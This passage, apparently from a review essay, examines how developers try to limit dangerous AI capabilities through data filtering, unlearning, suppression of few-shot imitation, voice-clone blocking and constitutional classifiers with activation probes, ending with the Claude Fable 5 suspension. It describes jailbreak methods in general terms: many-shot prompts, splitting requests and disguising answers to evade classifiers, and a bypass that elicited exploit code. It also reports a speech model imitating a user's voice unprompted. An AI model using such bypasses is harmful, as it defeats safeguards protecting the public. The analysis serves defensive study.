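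The ratios within one experiment are therefore more informative than the totals. They suggest that gradient ascent during pretraining adds to the resistance that filtering provides, but they don't show whether it makes a model weaker or stronger than the *Deep Ignorance* models. Neither total shows how hard it would be to restore a real weapons capability, because none of these experiments tried to measure that.

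### Copying a suppressed model into a fresh network

A developer who already has a trained model might avoid labelling the whole training set by using distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher model's outputs. In their first experiment with English and Korean, Lee and colleagues used an ideal teacher, a model that had never seen Korean. They then replaced it with a bilingual model that had gone through ordinary unlearning. This teacher could still relearn Korean quickly, but a fresh student that copied it could not. In some cases the student relearned Korean nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

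This works because the student starts from random weights and learns only from the teacher's outputs. The teacher's weights still contain Korean, but unlearning has kept it out of those outputs, so the student has nothing to learn the language from.

The student inherits any unwanted capability the teacher still shows, so the teacher's unlearning has to be thorough. In an arithmetic version of the experiment, where multiplication and division were the unwanted skills, the teacher's accuracy on them was 6.8% after RMU and 1.3% after a method that made its answers as uncertain as possible. The RMU teacher's student relearned the skills faster.

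Training a new network is expensive. To lower the cost, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model instead of starting afresh, then repair it by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

Here N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the original is lost. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = β = 1 the network is entirely new. With more damage, relearning was slower and the repair required more computing power. At its strongest, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing power and labels for only 0.01% of the data.

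That result comes from very small models with cleanly separated skills. The method slowed relearning on WMDP in a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, but it lowered the MMLU score by nearly 5%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the repair stage, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. A large developer could afford much more, and many already distil big models into smaller ones to save money, so adding an unlearning step first might cost them little. For the largest model in a family, though, the method would cost nearly as much as a second pretraining run.

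### Naming the danger in advance

Filtering requires a description of the danger before training starts. O'Brien and colleagues could build their word list because specialists had already assembled the WMDP documents. Nobody had a comparable list for Claude Mythos Preview's unplanned hacking ability. A developer who discovers such an ability in a finished model must train again or use another method. Distillation and moving knowledge between experts are more flexible because they start from a finished model, but they also need examples of what to remove.

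Labelling may also become harder at the frontier. Rathi and Radford used labelling models far more capable than the ones they were training, but the developer of the world's most capable model has no stronger model to use. However, Rathi and Radford found that a token classifier could outperform the weaker classifier that had labelled its training examples, which suggests that the labels needn't be perfect.

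### Inferring what the filter removed

Even a filter that removes every explicit statement of a fact leaves hints about it in the training data. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could reconstruct a missing fact from such hints. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements about the distance and direction between known cities and five others identified only by labels such as "City 50337". Afterwards, the model could say that City 50337 was Paris, name its country and suggest what people eat there, without examples in the prompt or written reasoning. In other tasks, models worked out the bias of a coin from single flips and the definition of a function from pairs of inputs and outputs.

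When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt, the model did worse, so it had apparently formed the conclusion during training. A developer checking the training documents one by one would have found nothing to remove. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups this result with later evidence that models can describe behaviour they have only seen in examples.

But the task was much easier than reconstructing a weapons protocol. The model had about 5,000 statements on each city, all pointing to the same answer, and it already had detailed knowledge of Paris. Even so, it performed unreliably and failed to learn some of the functions. O'Brien and colleagues' results also count against the worry, at least for small models. Their models were trained on plenty of ordinary biology and still scored at chance on the stricter version of the test. The worry is greater for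 more capable models. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task that Treutlein and colleagues gave both, and current models are far more capable than either. Many can also reason at length before answering, so they may be able to deduce a missing step when asked for it, even if they had not inferred it during training.

### Separable knowledge and general skill

Filtering works best when the dangerous ability depends on specific facts from a small, recognisable set of documents. For example, a model can't infer which mutations let a virus spread through the air, and few texts describe them, so a developer can remove those texts without making the model worse at law or programming. O'Brien and colleagues propose that this is why filtering worked for biology when other researchers had less success with toxic language, which requires no specialised knowledge. Bengio and colleagues also conclude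 that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

Hacking is mostly a skill. Writing an exploit means reading code closely, working out how it will handle input its author did not expect, and writing a program that takes advantage of that behavior. A developer could filter out published exploits and security manuals, but ordinary code, bug reports and programming lessons teach much the same skills, and removing those too would make the model bad at programming. This fits Anthropic's explanation that Mythos Preview's hacking ability resulted from general improvements.

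Jin and colleagues' method lowered the Qwen3.5 model's WMDP cybersecurity score from 57.6% to 28.2%, close to what guessing would give, and its MMLU score by less than two points. But the WMDP questions test knowledge about hacking, and a model could forget the names of attack techniques and still find a flaw in a program. Their tests of general ability did not include programming, so the results do not show whether the model could still write code or exploits. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a related problem in their own method. Their classifier finds text that contains medical knowledge, which is not necessarily the text that gives a model its medical capability.

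Much of the help a weapons builder would want lies between these cases. Working out why a virology experiment failed takes both facts about viruses, which a filter can remove, and general skill in reasoning about experiments, which it can't. A filtered model would probably do this badly unless the user supplied the missing facts. Premise 3 therefore holds up well for hacking. For biology, whether it holds depends on how much of the missing knowledge a user could find and put in the prompt.

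### Small models and proxy subjects

The largest model trained from scratch in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once an unfiltered version could answer half of the WMDP biology questions. The other experiments used smaller models, with medicine, general biology or a foreign language as a substitute for dangerous knowledge. None of the models was capable enough to help with a weapon, even without filtering.

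Several results improved with model size. Rathi and Radford found that filtering handicapped larger models more, Shilov and colleagues found that less knowledge leaked as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, and the advantage of Glarou and Jaggi's method over filtering widened. But larger models also learn more from each example. In Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning attacks, larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining text to recover. Rathi and Radford warn that the benefit of filtering could reverse at a large enough scale, if a very capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few documents the filter missed. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If missed documents behave the same way, larger models will need more accurate filters.

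### What developers say they filter

Developers filter their training data but disclose little about it. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned removing harmful content, but that none had said precisely what they removed, how they found it, how much there was or how they checked that the filter had worked.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is more specific about its categories. The developers of Beam, a language model, removed duplicate text, unnecessary personal data and sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" material. They say future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms, which suggests that this round had no dedicated filter for weapons knowledge. A developer that says it filters "harmful content" could mean a filter like Beam's or one like O'Brien and colleagues'. Without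 more detail, people outside the company have no good reason to assume that its model lacks knowledge of how to grow a pathogen.

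## Few-shot imitation, an ability with no training data of its own

A model can learn from its prompt even if its training data was filtered perfectly. A user can supply facts that the developer removed, or show the model examples of behaviour that the developer trained away. The last clause of premise 3 depends on this ability, so the case for gates would be weaker if developers could remove the ability without ruining the model.

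### A prompt that teaches a rule

Suppose a user types "plum = PLUM (4), cherry = CHERRY (6), fig =". A capable model will continue with "FIG (3)". The prompt doesn't state a rule, but the two examples show that each word should be written in capitals and followed by its number of letters. If the examples had paired each fruit with its French name, the same model would have written "figue". The weights are the same in both cases and don't change afterwards.

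In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trace the first demonstration of few-shot imitation to OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. They note that examples in the prompt improve translation, summarisation, arithmetic and reasoning, and give users precise control over a model's output.

Some few-shot tasks only require the model to copy something from the prompt, such as the first word of a list. In others, like the fig example, the answer appears nowhere in the prompt. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues call the first kind extractive and the second abstractive in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025). Early explanations of few-shot imitation were mostly about copying.

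### How predicting text produces it

Ordinary text repeats itself. If a news article introduces someone called Amina Okonkwo and the word "Amina" appears again, the best guess for the next word is "Okonkwo", even if the name never occurred in training. In the general text that Şahin and colleagues used, 31.7% of tokens completed a pair of tokens that had appeared earlier in the same passage. A model that copies from earlier in the passage predicts many of these tokens correctly, so pretraining rewards copying regardless of subject.

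Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied the parts of the network that do this. They work in two stages:

1. An attention head in an early layer attaches to each token a record of the token before it. "Okonkwo" now carries the information that it followed "Amina".
2. When "Amina" appears again, a head in a later layer, called an induction head, finds the token that followed "Amina" last time and makes it more likely to come next.

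In small models, induction heads appeared over a short stretch of training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text. This suggested that induction heads cause few-shot imitation in general.

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues varied the training data instead. Models learned from the prompt when items came in clusters and when there were many rare classes of item, and the effect was stronger when an item's meaning changed with its context. Natural language has all these properties. A surname may appear ten times in one article and never again, and "bank" means different things in different documents. The data had this effect in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, but not in recurrent networks, an older type.

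### Which heads carry the ability

Yin and Steinhardt (2025) later found, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, that copying is not the main mechanism. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output is a compact code for the task that the examples show. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so they no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on prompts with the correct answers and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

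The experimenters disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads in 12 models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, by fixing each head's output at its average. Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, as long as the experimenters spared those that also ranked highly as function-vector heads. Earlier researchers had reached a different conclusion largely because they measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. Induction heads matter more for that improvement because much of it comes from copying.

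Disabling the small share of heads that few-shot imitation mostly depends on might remove the ability, but we don't know whether the model could still follow instructions or write a program, because Yin and Steinhardt measured only few-shot accuracy and the prediction of ordinary text. Someone who wanted a model that couldn't use supplied facts would also have to disable the heads that fetch information from the prompt. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identifies such heads in four families of models, where they make up less than 5% of all heads. Models without them failed to find information in long texts and made things up. The same heads strongly affect step-by-step reasoning, which requires a model to refer back to the question and to its own earlier steps. Without them, a model would be of little use for summarising a report or working on a long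 program.

### Attempts to weaken it

No set of documents teaches few-shot imitation in the way that virology papers teach virology, so a document filter has nothing to remove. The strongest evidence that the ability can still be affected comes from Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*. They looked for pairs of phrases in the same passage that follow a similar template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "infant mortality in 2013". They detected these pairs by training a small model on the earlier phrase for one step and checking whether it became better at predicting the later one.

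They then replaced the last token of each later phrase with a random one and continued training GPT-2 models on the damaged text. Few-shot accuracy, measured as the margin over guessing, fell by an average of 51%. Damaging the same number of randomly chosen tokens lowered it by only 1.5%. When the researchers fine-tuned both groups of models on the same tasks, they did about equally well, so the first group could still learn the tasks but had become worse at picking them up from a prompt.

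Few-shot imitation can therefore be weakened selectively, at least in small models on simple tasks, but this is far from a usable defence. The paired phrases include repeated names, page layouts and ordinary grammar, and occur in text on every subject, so a developer would have to corrupt the whole training set rather than leave part of it out. Based on the averages that Chen and colleagues report, the reduction in this ability was also smaller in larger models, at about 71% in the smallest (117 million parameters) and 38% in the largest (1.6 billion).

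Şahin and colleagues tried to remove the reward for copying. They trained a billion-parameter model from scratch and, during training, ignored its predictions wherever a token completed a pair that had already appeared. The model's accuracy at copying repeated random sequences was 66% below that of an ordinary model. On 34 tasks whose answers weren't there to copy, however, its average few-shot accuracy was 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers also kept the right answer out of the examples, it scored 22.1%, against 15.1% for the ordinary model. Suppressing copying left the more general ability intact, but it made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text, which is full of repetition.

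The ability can also fade by itself. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained models on artificial data that they could predict either from the prompt or from memory. The models first learned to use the prompt, then shifted to memorised answers as training continued. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) describes training methods that change the balance between the two. But memory alone is not enough to predict real text, which keeps introducing new names, definitions and arguments, or to help users with documents that the model has never seen, so a developer has strong reasons to preserve the ability.

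A more promising approach is to stop the model learning from the prompt on one subject only. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, circuit breaking did this for dangerous biology, but it failed after they fine-tuned the model. Because this approach depends on recognising the subject, it is closer to refusing a request than to removing the ability.

### The UnUnlearning argument

*UnUnlearning* uses few-shot imitation to argue that no form of unlearning can control what a model helps people do. Its authors, from Google DeepMind, define "ununlearning" as using the prompt to put back knowledge that a model has lost or never had. If M is the original model, M̂ is the model after unlearning and x is a request about the forbidden subject, ununlearning succeeds when:

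M̂(prompt + x) ≈ M(x)

With the right text in front of the request, the altered model answers much as the original did. The argument has five steps:

1. Forbidden knowledge consists of simpler pieces. In the paper's example, a tiger is a cat that is big and striped.
2. Permitted knowledge uses the same pieces. A zebra is also big and striped, so a developer who wants the model to discuss zebras has to keep them.
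3. A capable model can learn a new concept from a description in the prompt.
4. A user who describes a big, striped cat can therefore get the model to reason about tigers, even under another name.
5. The best that unlearning can do is to match a model that never saw a tiger, and the same description works on that model. Unlearning is therefore not enough, and developers also need to filter requests and answers.

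The argument doesn't depend on any weakness in current methods, so it would hold even if Łucki and colleagues' findings about hidden knowledge were all wrong.

Step 3 is the weakest because it is true only to a degree. The paper concedes that models can't do every task perfectly from a description, and it contains no experiments. O'Brien and colleagues provide some evidence, since their filtered models could answer questions about dangerous biology when given the relevant abstract. However, they had asked for questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract. The result shows that a model can find an answer it was never taught in a text it is given, which is much easier than working out a recipe from a definition.

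Examples that don't contain the missing facts help much less. When O'Brien and colleagues put 16 sample questions with answers in the prompt, their filtered models still did worse than an unfiltered model on other dangerous questions. Behaviour is easier to restore than knowledge. The same researchers found that models others had trained on text filtered for toxicity were vulnerable to prompts containing examples.

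### When the user has to bring the knowledge

How much danger remains depends on what the user must already have. If the prompt has to contain a complete protocol, the model adds little beyond explanation and translation. The danger is greater if the user supplies one missing piece and the model deduces the rest from ordinary chemistry, as in *UnUnlearning*'s example of a model that has lost the word "bomb" but not the chemistry. A user who has found the right papers but can't apply them falls between these cases. A capable model could explain the papers, adapt them to the equipment at hand and suggest why a step had failed, and much of the uplift for a novice would probably come from this kind of help.

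Filtering still helps against such a user, because someone new to a subject often doesn't know which fact is missing. Search tools remove much of that protection, because a model that can search the web can look for the missing facts itself, so the user no longer has to identify or find them. O'Brien and colleagues accept that filtering may be less effective wherever harmful information is easy to search for. It should work better for knowledge that isn't on the public web, such as unpublished results or the practical skill that laboratories pass on in person.

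Search also gives the developer another place for a gate. A company that hosts a model can block searches on certain subjects or screen the returned pages before the model reads them.

### Prompts filled with examples

Few-shot imitation can also work against refusal training. In 2024, Anil and colleagues found that a prompt containing enough examples of a model complying with harmful requests could lead the model reading it to comply too. Further fine-tuning raised the number of examples needed, but compliance still became more likely with more examples, following the same trend. Screening the prompt before it reached the model worked better.

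Ackerman and Panickssery have since found that fine-tuning can change the trend. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 4,000 examples in which it refused at the end of such a prompt or continued a harmless conversation. After that, adding more harmful examples to the prompt had much less effect, and often none. The model could still learn a harmless pattern from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before. The defence worked best when the researchers also simulated a host that removes the markers showing who is speaking, so an attacker has to invent substitutes.

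This improves on the 2024 result, but the model could read only about 8,000 tokens at a time, which limited most of the tests to 48 examples. Many current models accept far longer prompts, and a trend that looks flat over 48 examples may not stay flat over thousands. The training also counts as suppression under the definitions used so far, because it changes what the model does with a harmful pattern but leaves its ability to follow patterns in place.

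Another defence uses imitation. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) treats the effect of the harmful examples as similar to a small amount of fine-tuning and counters it with one fixed example of safe behaviour. This requires no training or access to the weights.

### Copying a voice from a short recording

Voice cloning is a form of few-shot imitation. A speech model takes a text and a recording of someone speaking, which can be as short as three seconds, and reads the text aloud in that person's voice. It can do this even if the speaker was not in its training data. People use these models to make audio content and to help those who have difficulty speaking, but criminals can also use them to impersonate a victim's relative or a public figure.

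Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, tried to stop one of these models, VoiceBox, from copying the voices of ten particular people. They first retrained it from scratch without those people's recordings, which is the "gold standard" and meets the usual definition of successful removal. A separate speaker-recognition model then scored how closely each generated voice matched the real one, with 1 as the maximum. The average score fell only from 0.708 to 0.687, so retraining gave the ten people almost no protection. The retrained model had never heard them, but it could still copy their voices from the recording in the prompt, as *UnUnlearning* predicts.

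Their own method trains the model to ignore recordings of the listed speakers. If x is a recording of a listed speaker and y is the text, the original model θ first reads y with no recording, which produces a random voice. The altered model θ⁻ then learns to produce that voice even when it receives the recording:

θ⁻(x, y) ≈ θ(y)

At the same time, the method trains the model normally on everyone else. Similarity for the ten speakers fell to 0.169, about the score for recordings of two different people, while for other speakers it fell only from 0.649 to 0.631. The method also worked for a person who was not in the training data. Gradient ascent made the model worse at copying all voices.

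This blocks chosen voices without removing the ability to clone. The developer has to list everyone who needs protection. The altered model must still pick up what distinguishes the listed speakers' voices, because it has to respond differently to them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that protecting one person could stop the model from working for others who sound similar.

The approach may be less reliable than it first appeared. Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, rebuilt Kim and colleagues' method on another speech model, F5-TTS. Similarity for ten listed speakers fell only from 0.657 to 0.510, and for other people it fell from 0.678 to 0.549. A rebuilt method may do worse than the original because it is tuned less carefully, but a developer would face the same difficulty.

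Their alternative leaves the weights alone and changes the model's activations while it is speaking. They average the activations for 30 ordinary speakers and find the direction S, a vector of length 1, that leads from this average to the listed speaker. At selected layers, they replace the activation X with:

X − α(X · S)S

The product X · S measures how much of the activation lies in the speaker's direction. Setting α to 1 would remove exactly that part, and the method uses 1.2 to remove slightly more. For people who were not in the training data, similarity fell from 0.668 to 0.488. The effect is partial, but adding a person to the list takes one recording and no training, and other users' voices are unaffected. Like a gate, the method works only while the developer is running the model.

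In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) used a third speech model, StyleTTS2, to test what happens as the list grows. They tried several ways of changing the model's weights and compared them with filters that replace a listed speaker's recording with someone else's before the model receives it. The scores below measure how well each approach separates listed speakers from everyone else. A score of 1 means the model always copies permitted voices more closely than listed ones, and 0.5 means it treats both the same.

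| Listed speakers | Best change to the weights | Automatic filter | Filter that always identifies the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 15 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.91 |

Changing the weights worked well for one speaker, although speech produced from that speaker's recordings became harder to understand. It achieved little with 100 speakers, which Lertpetchpun and colleagues attribute to voices crowding together inside the model. The perfect filter worked as well with 100 speakers as with one.

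The automatic filter failed because it blocked too much. It used the default threshold of a standard speaker-recognition model and apparently replaced almost everyone's recording, since similarity fell about as far for permitted speakers as for listed ones. A better threshold might have helped, but this kind of gate depends on telling speakers apart, and no real filter always identifies the speaker. The researchers also used no human listeners.

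OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a speaking model that, in rare cases during testing, began to imitate the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI avoided the need for a list of protected people by allowing only a few preset voices, which it had made with actors, and training the model to use them. Since the model could still produce another voice, OpenAI added a classifier that checks the audio as the model produces it and stops the output if the speaker doesn't match the chosen preset.

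In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the preset voice. About 4% of its alarms were false in English and 5% in other languages. OpenAI says it may cut off more conversations than necessary in those other languages. The test samples included other preset voices, human recordings and cases where the model had copied a voice from the prompt. These samples are weaker evidence of how the classifier would perform against someone trying to fool it, and Lertpetchpun and colleagues cite successful attacks on speaker-recognition systems.

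This gate protects everyone, including people unknown to OpenAI, because the classifier only has to recognise a few approved voices. It also prevents people from using GPT-4o to clone any voice, even their own. OpenAI could accept that restriction because a voice assistant needs only a few voices. A text model has no equivalent short list of acceptable answers, so a text classifier has to recognise harmful ones, many of which look much like legitimate science or programming.

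## Classifiers that block or reroute dangerous requests

A text classifier has to learn to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones within subjects such as virology and network security, and its only input is usually the text of the conversation.

### From written rules to a blocked request

Developers usually start with written rules, often called a constitution. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open-weight classifier, explains that a list of forbidden topics isn't enough because a topic such as cyber abuse covers both attacks and defence against them. Each rule in HaloGuard's constitution therefore describes both the behaviour to block and the legitimate uses to allow, such as defensive analysis, journalism, legal discussion and support for victims.

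The rest of the process has four steps:

1. A language model writes training examples from the rules, on both sides of the line. The developer adds a large number of ordinary, harmless conversations.
2. The developer trains a smaller model on these examples to score how likely a request or answer is to be harmful.
3. The developer sets a threshold, often by checking what share of ordinary conversations would exceed it.
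4. When someone uses the main model, the classifier scores the conversation. If the score passes the threshold, the system stops the answer or sends the request to a less capable model.

Developers don't have to collect real requests from weapons builders, and they can respond to a new threat by rewriting the rules, generating new examples and retraining the classifier.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used this process to build two classifiers. One checks the request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway through. The request classifier also looks for prompts designed to fool the answer classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that this system refused 0.38% of production traffic and required 23% more compute, which made it hard to deploy.

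### Ten harmful requests in a million

Even when a classifier refuses fewer than 1% of requests, most of those it refuses can be harmless, because harmful requests are much rarer than that. Suppose 10 of every million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. In every million requests, it would flag about 10 harmful ones and 5,000 harmless ones.

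| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful requests | about 10 | about 0.1 |
| 999,990 harmless requests | about 5,000 | about 995,000 |

Only about one flag in 500 is correct. In every ten million requests, catching all the harmful ones instead of 99% would stop one more harmful request, while halving the rate of false flags would spare 25,000 harmless ones. A developer who banned users after a single flag would ban about 500 innocent people for each attacker.

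The 99% figure also holds only for attackers who try once. If an attacker makes 100 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A real attacker also learns from each failure. But an account that triggers the classifier a hundred times is easy to notice, so flags are more useful to a developer who also looks for patterns across a user's requests.

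### Reading the request and the answer together

Testers found two general ways past the 2025 design. Some prompts split a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless separately. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt, which the answer classifier never saw. Two such tricks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science exam from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues worried about the gap between those two scores because it suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's performance less.

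An exchange classifier then replaced the pair. It scores the request, then keeps scoring the answer as it is generated, with the request in view. This took 50% more compute, so the next version added a first classifier that needs less. The first classifier reads every exchange and passes about 10% of them to the exchange classifier. It can be oversensitive because the exchanges it flags are only checked again. In the final version, the first classifier is a probe, which reads the model's internal activity and needs even less compute.

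Cunningham and colleagues compared the systems by offering testers bounties for a single jailbreak that would get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Production traffic flagged |
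|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8% | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

The older design has a lower refusal rate here than the 0.38% in the original work because Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it and set their own thresholds. They measured the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of every million exchanges, the probe sent about 55,000 to the second stage, and the system flagged about 500. If those 500 included all 10 harmful requests from the earlier example, about one flag in 50 would be correct.

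The saving in computation is large and well supported. The evidence that each new version is harder to break is weaker because serious jailbreaks were rare. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours. At the older design's rate, they would have found fewer than four in that many attempts, so some of the improvement could be luck. No tester got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system. However, according to a footnote, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

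### Probes on the model's own activations

A probe doesn't read text. It reads the activations that the guarded model produces as it processes each token. The simplest kind calculates:

p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t is the list of activations from every layer at token t. W holds one learned weight for each activation, b is a learned constant, σ is the S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, and p_t is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The model has to compute ψ_t anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

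Training a probe is harder than running one, because each training label covers a whole exchange while the probe has to produce a score at every token. If two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one goes on to nerve agents, ordinary training would label the opening harmful in one and harmless in the other. The probe would then learn to give the opening a 50% probability of being harmful.

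Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token couldn't set off an alarm. Then they weighted the loss at each position by:

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ)

Here z̄_t is the averaged score before σ is applied, the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange, and τ is a constant set to 1. A position with a score of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4. In a harmful exchange, training therefore concentrates on the part where the probe detects harm and mostly ignores the harmless opening. In a harmless exchange, training heavily penalizes any confident false alarm, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to stop the answer.

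About 1.4% of attacks got past the probe in a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges with human attackers. That nearly matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, although the probe wrongly flagged scientific questions more often. The two made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either one alone. The final system adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the classifier's. A likely reason the probe helps is that a model has to work out what a disguised request means before it can answer, so the meaning may be visible in its activations even when the text hides it. But the attackers in these recordings couldn't adapt to the probe, so a determined attacker could probably succeed more than 1.4% of the time.

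### Fallback and the safety margin

With fallback, a user whose request is flagged still gets an answer, but from a less capable model. The loss from a false flag is only the difference in quality between the two models' answers. In the example of a million requests, if the weaker model's answers are 90% as useful, the developer could send it 5,000 harmless requests with the same total loss as refusing 500.

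When a flag is correct, fallback still gives the attacker whatever help the weaker model will provide, so the classifier protects only against the additional help the stronger model could give. Fallback works if the weaker model lacks the dangerous capability or has good enough safeguards of its own.

A developer can block more requests when wrongly blocking a harmless one does less harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the company sets its classifiers to block, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. The margin catches some harmful requests that look slightly more innocent than they are. It also protects against weak jailbreaks, because a trick that makes a request look only a little safer to the classifier may let through something in the margin but not the most dangerous requests.

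A safety margin causes the classifier to flag more harmless requests, because it doesn't improve the classifier's ability to tell them from dangerous ones. These false flags mostly affect people whose legitimate work resembles an attack, such as virologists and network defenders.

### The launch and suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic relied heavily on both ideas when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It gave a small group of trusted partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 had a much larger safety margin than any earlier Anthropic model, and flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that it, the American and British governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

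Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals inside or outside the country, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify flaws in software. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic objected that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. When Anthropic repeated the work, weaker models including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic lists, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

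Press reports give several reasons for the government's action. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy's warning to senior officials, fears of unauthorised Chinese access and concern about cybersecurity. WIRED reported in June that officials wanted Anthropic to block all jailbreaks. *Fable 5 is back* (2026) cites a Tom's Hardware report in which David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the order. But Anthropic said on 12 June that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The public record doesn't show which account is right.

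No developer can currently meet the standard of blocking every jailbreak. Anthropic said so at the launch, and the British AI Security Institute's testing supports it. The government still had some reason for caution. The model was three days old, Anthropic had described its underlying hacking ability as exceptional, and a competent outside team had already got it to do something the safeguards were supposed to stop. Officials couldn't easily tell in a few days whether this was an isolated gap or a sign of a wider failure.

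Katie Moussouris, an independent expert who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report and sided mostly with Anthropic. Willison (2026) quotes an article in *The Atlantic* in which she says that Fable 5 refused to review deliberately insecure code for security problems but agreed to repair it, and that the testers then did some further work by hand. She called this "the model working as intended" for defence. Anthropic had sent her the report to get her opinion, though she said the company wasn't paying her.

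Her example shows why this subject is so hard for a classifier. Repairing a flaw requires finding it, so a system that allows repairs but blocks searches for flaws has to distinguish between two descriptions of nearly the same task.

The exploit code weakens Anthropic's defence that the bypass reached only into the safety margin and involved routine defensive work. Anthropic's list of what Fable 5's classifiers should stop, published after the model's return, classes exploit development as high-risk. The code is probably not dangerous, since even Haiku 4.5 can write such a demonstration, but by the company's own categories the bypass seems to have gone past the margin.

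### The return of Fable 5

Anthropic spent the next two weeks negotiating with the government and training a classifier against the Amazon technique. On 26 June, the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that day about "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

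The new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic, but it also flags more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging. The US government suspended the product, but Anthropic reports that the government's own AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

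The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it provides little evidence about future ones. The new classifier may also improve security less than the figure suggests, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws that Fable 5 found for Amazon. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request, the user gets much the same answer.

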